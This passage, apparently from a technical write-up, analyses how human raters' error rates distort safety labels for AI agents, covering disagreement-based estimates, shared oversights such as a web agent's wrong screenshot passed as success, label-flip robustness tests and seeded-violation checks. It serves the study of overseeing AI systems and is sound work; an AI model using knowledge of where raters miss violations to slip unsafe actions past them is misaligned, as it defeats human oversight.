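The designer can't reliably learn $m$ and $f$ from one label per run. A model with $P = 0.9$ and no misses gives the label the same probability as one with $P = 1$ and a miss rate of 0.1. Repeated labels help because disagreement between raters can be used to estimate their error rate. If both rates equal $m$ and two raters err independently, they disagree on a share $2m(1-m)$ of runs. The 20% disagreement in ForesightSafety-SAGE would then imply an error rate of about 11% per rater, and the 2.8% in LPS-Bench about 1.4%.

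Agreement can't reveal mistakes that raters share, because raters who all overlook the same detail still agree with each other. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 web-agent runs that had apparently succeeded according to earlier human labels, and judged 8 to be failures. In one, the agent had to find a picture of a desktop screenshot but chose one from a phone.

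A single miss rate is also too simple if some violations are easier to overlook than others, or if a second violation gives the rater another chance to notice. With a constant $m$ of 0.1, the probability of an unsafe label is 0.90 whether there are one or two collisions. If the rater instead had a separate 0.9 chance of noticing each collision, two collisions would raise that probability to 0.99.

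Gong and colleagues' method also uses a bounded safety loss, which is at most 1 for any segment before a fixed weight for each kind of label is applied. In tests on four simulated tasks with randomly flipped safety labels, the policies stayed within the cost limit on all four tasks with 10% of labels flipped, on three with 20% and on two with 30%. The tests don't isolate the effect of the bounded loss, and random flips do less harm than the mistakes of a rater who always overlooks the same thing.

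The designer can measure those mistakes by mixing simulated runs with known violations into the runs that raters label. If a rater passes 10 of 100 runs with a collision, the estimated miss rate for collisions is 0.1. Repeating the test with light scrapes would show whether they need a separate miss rate.
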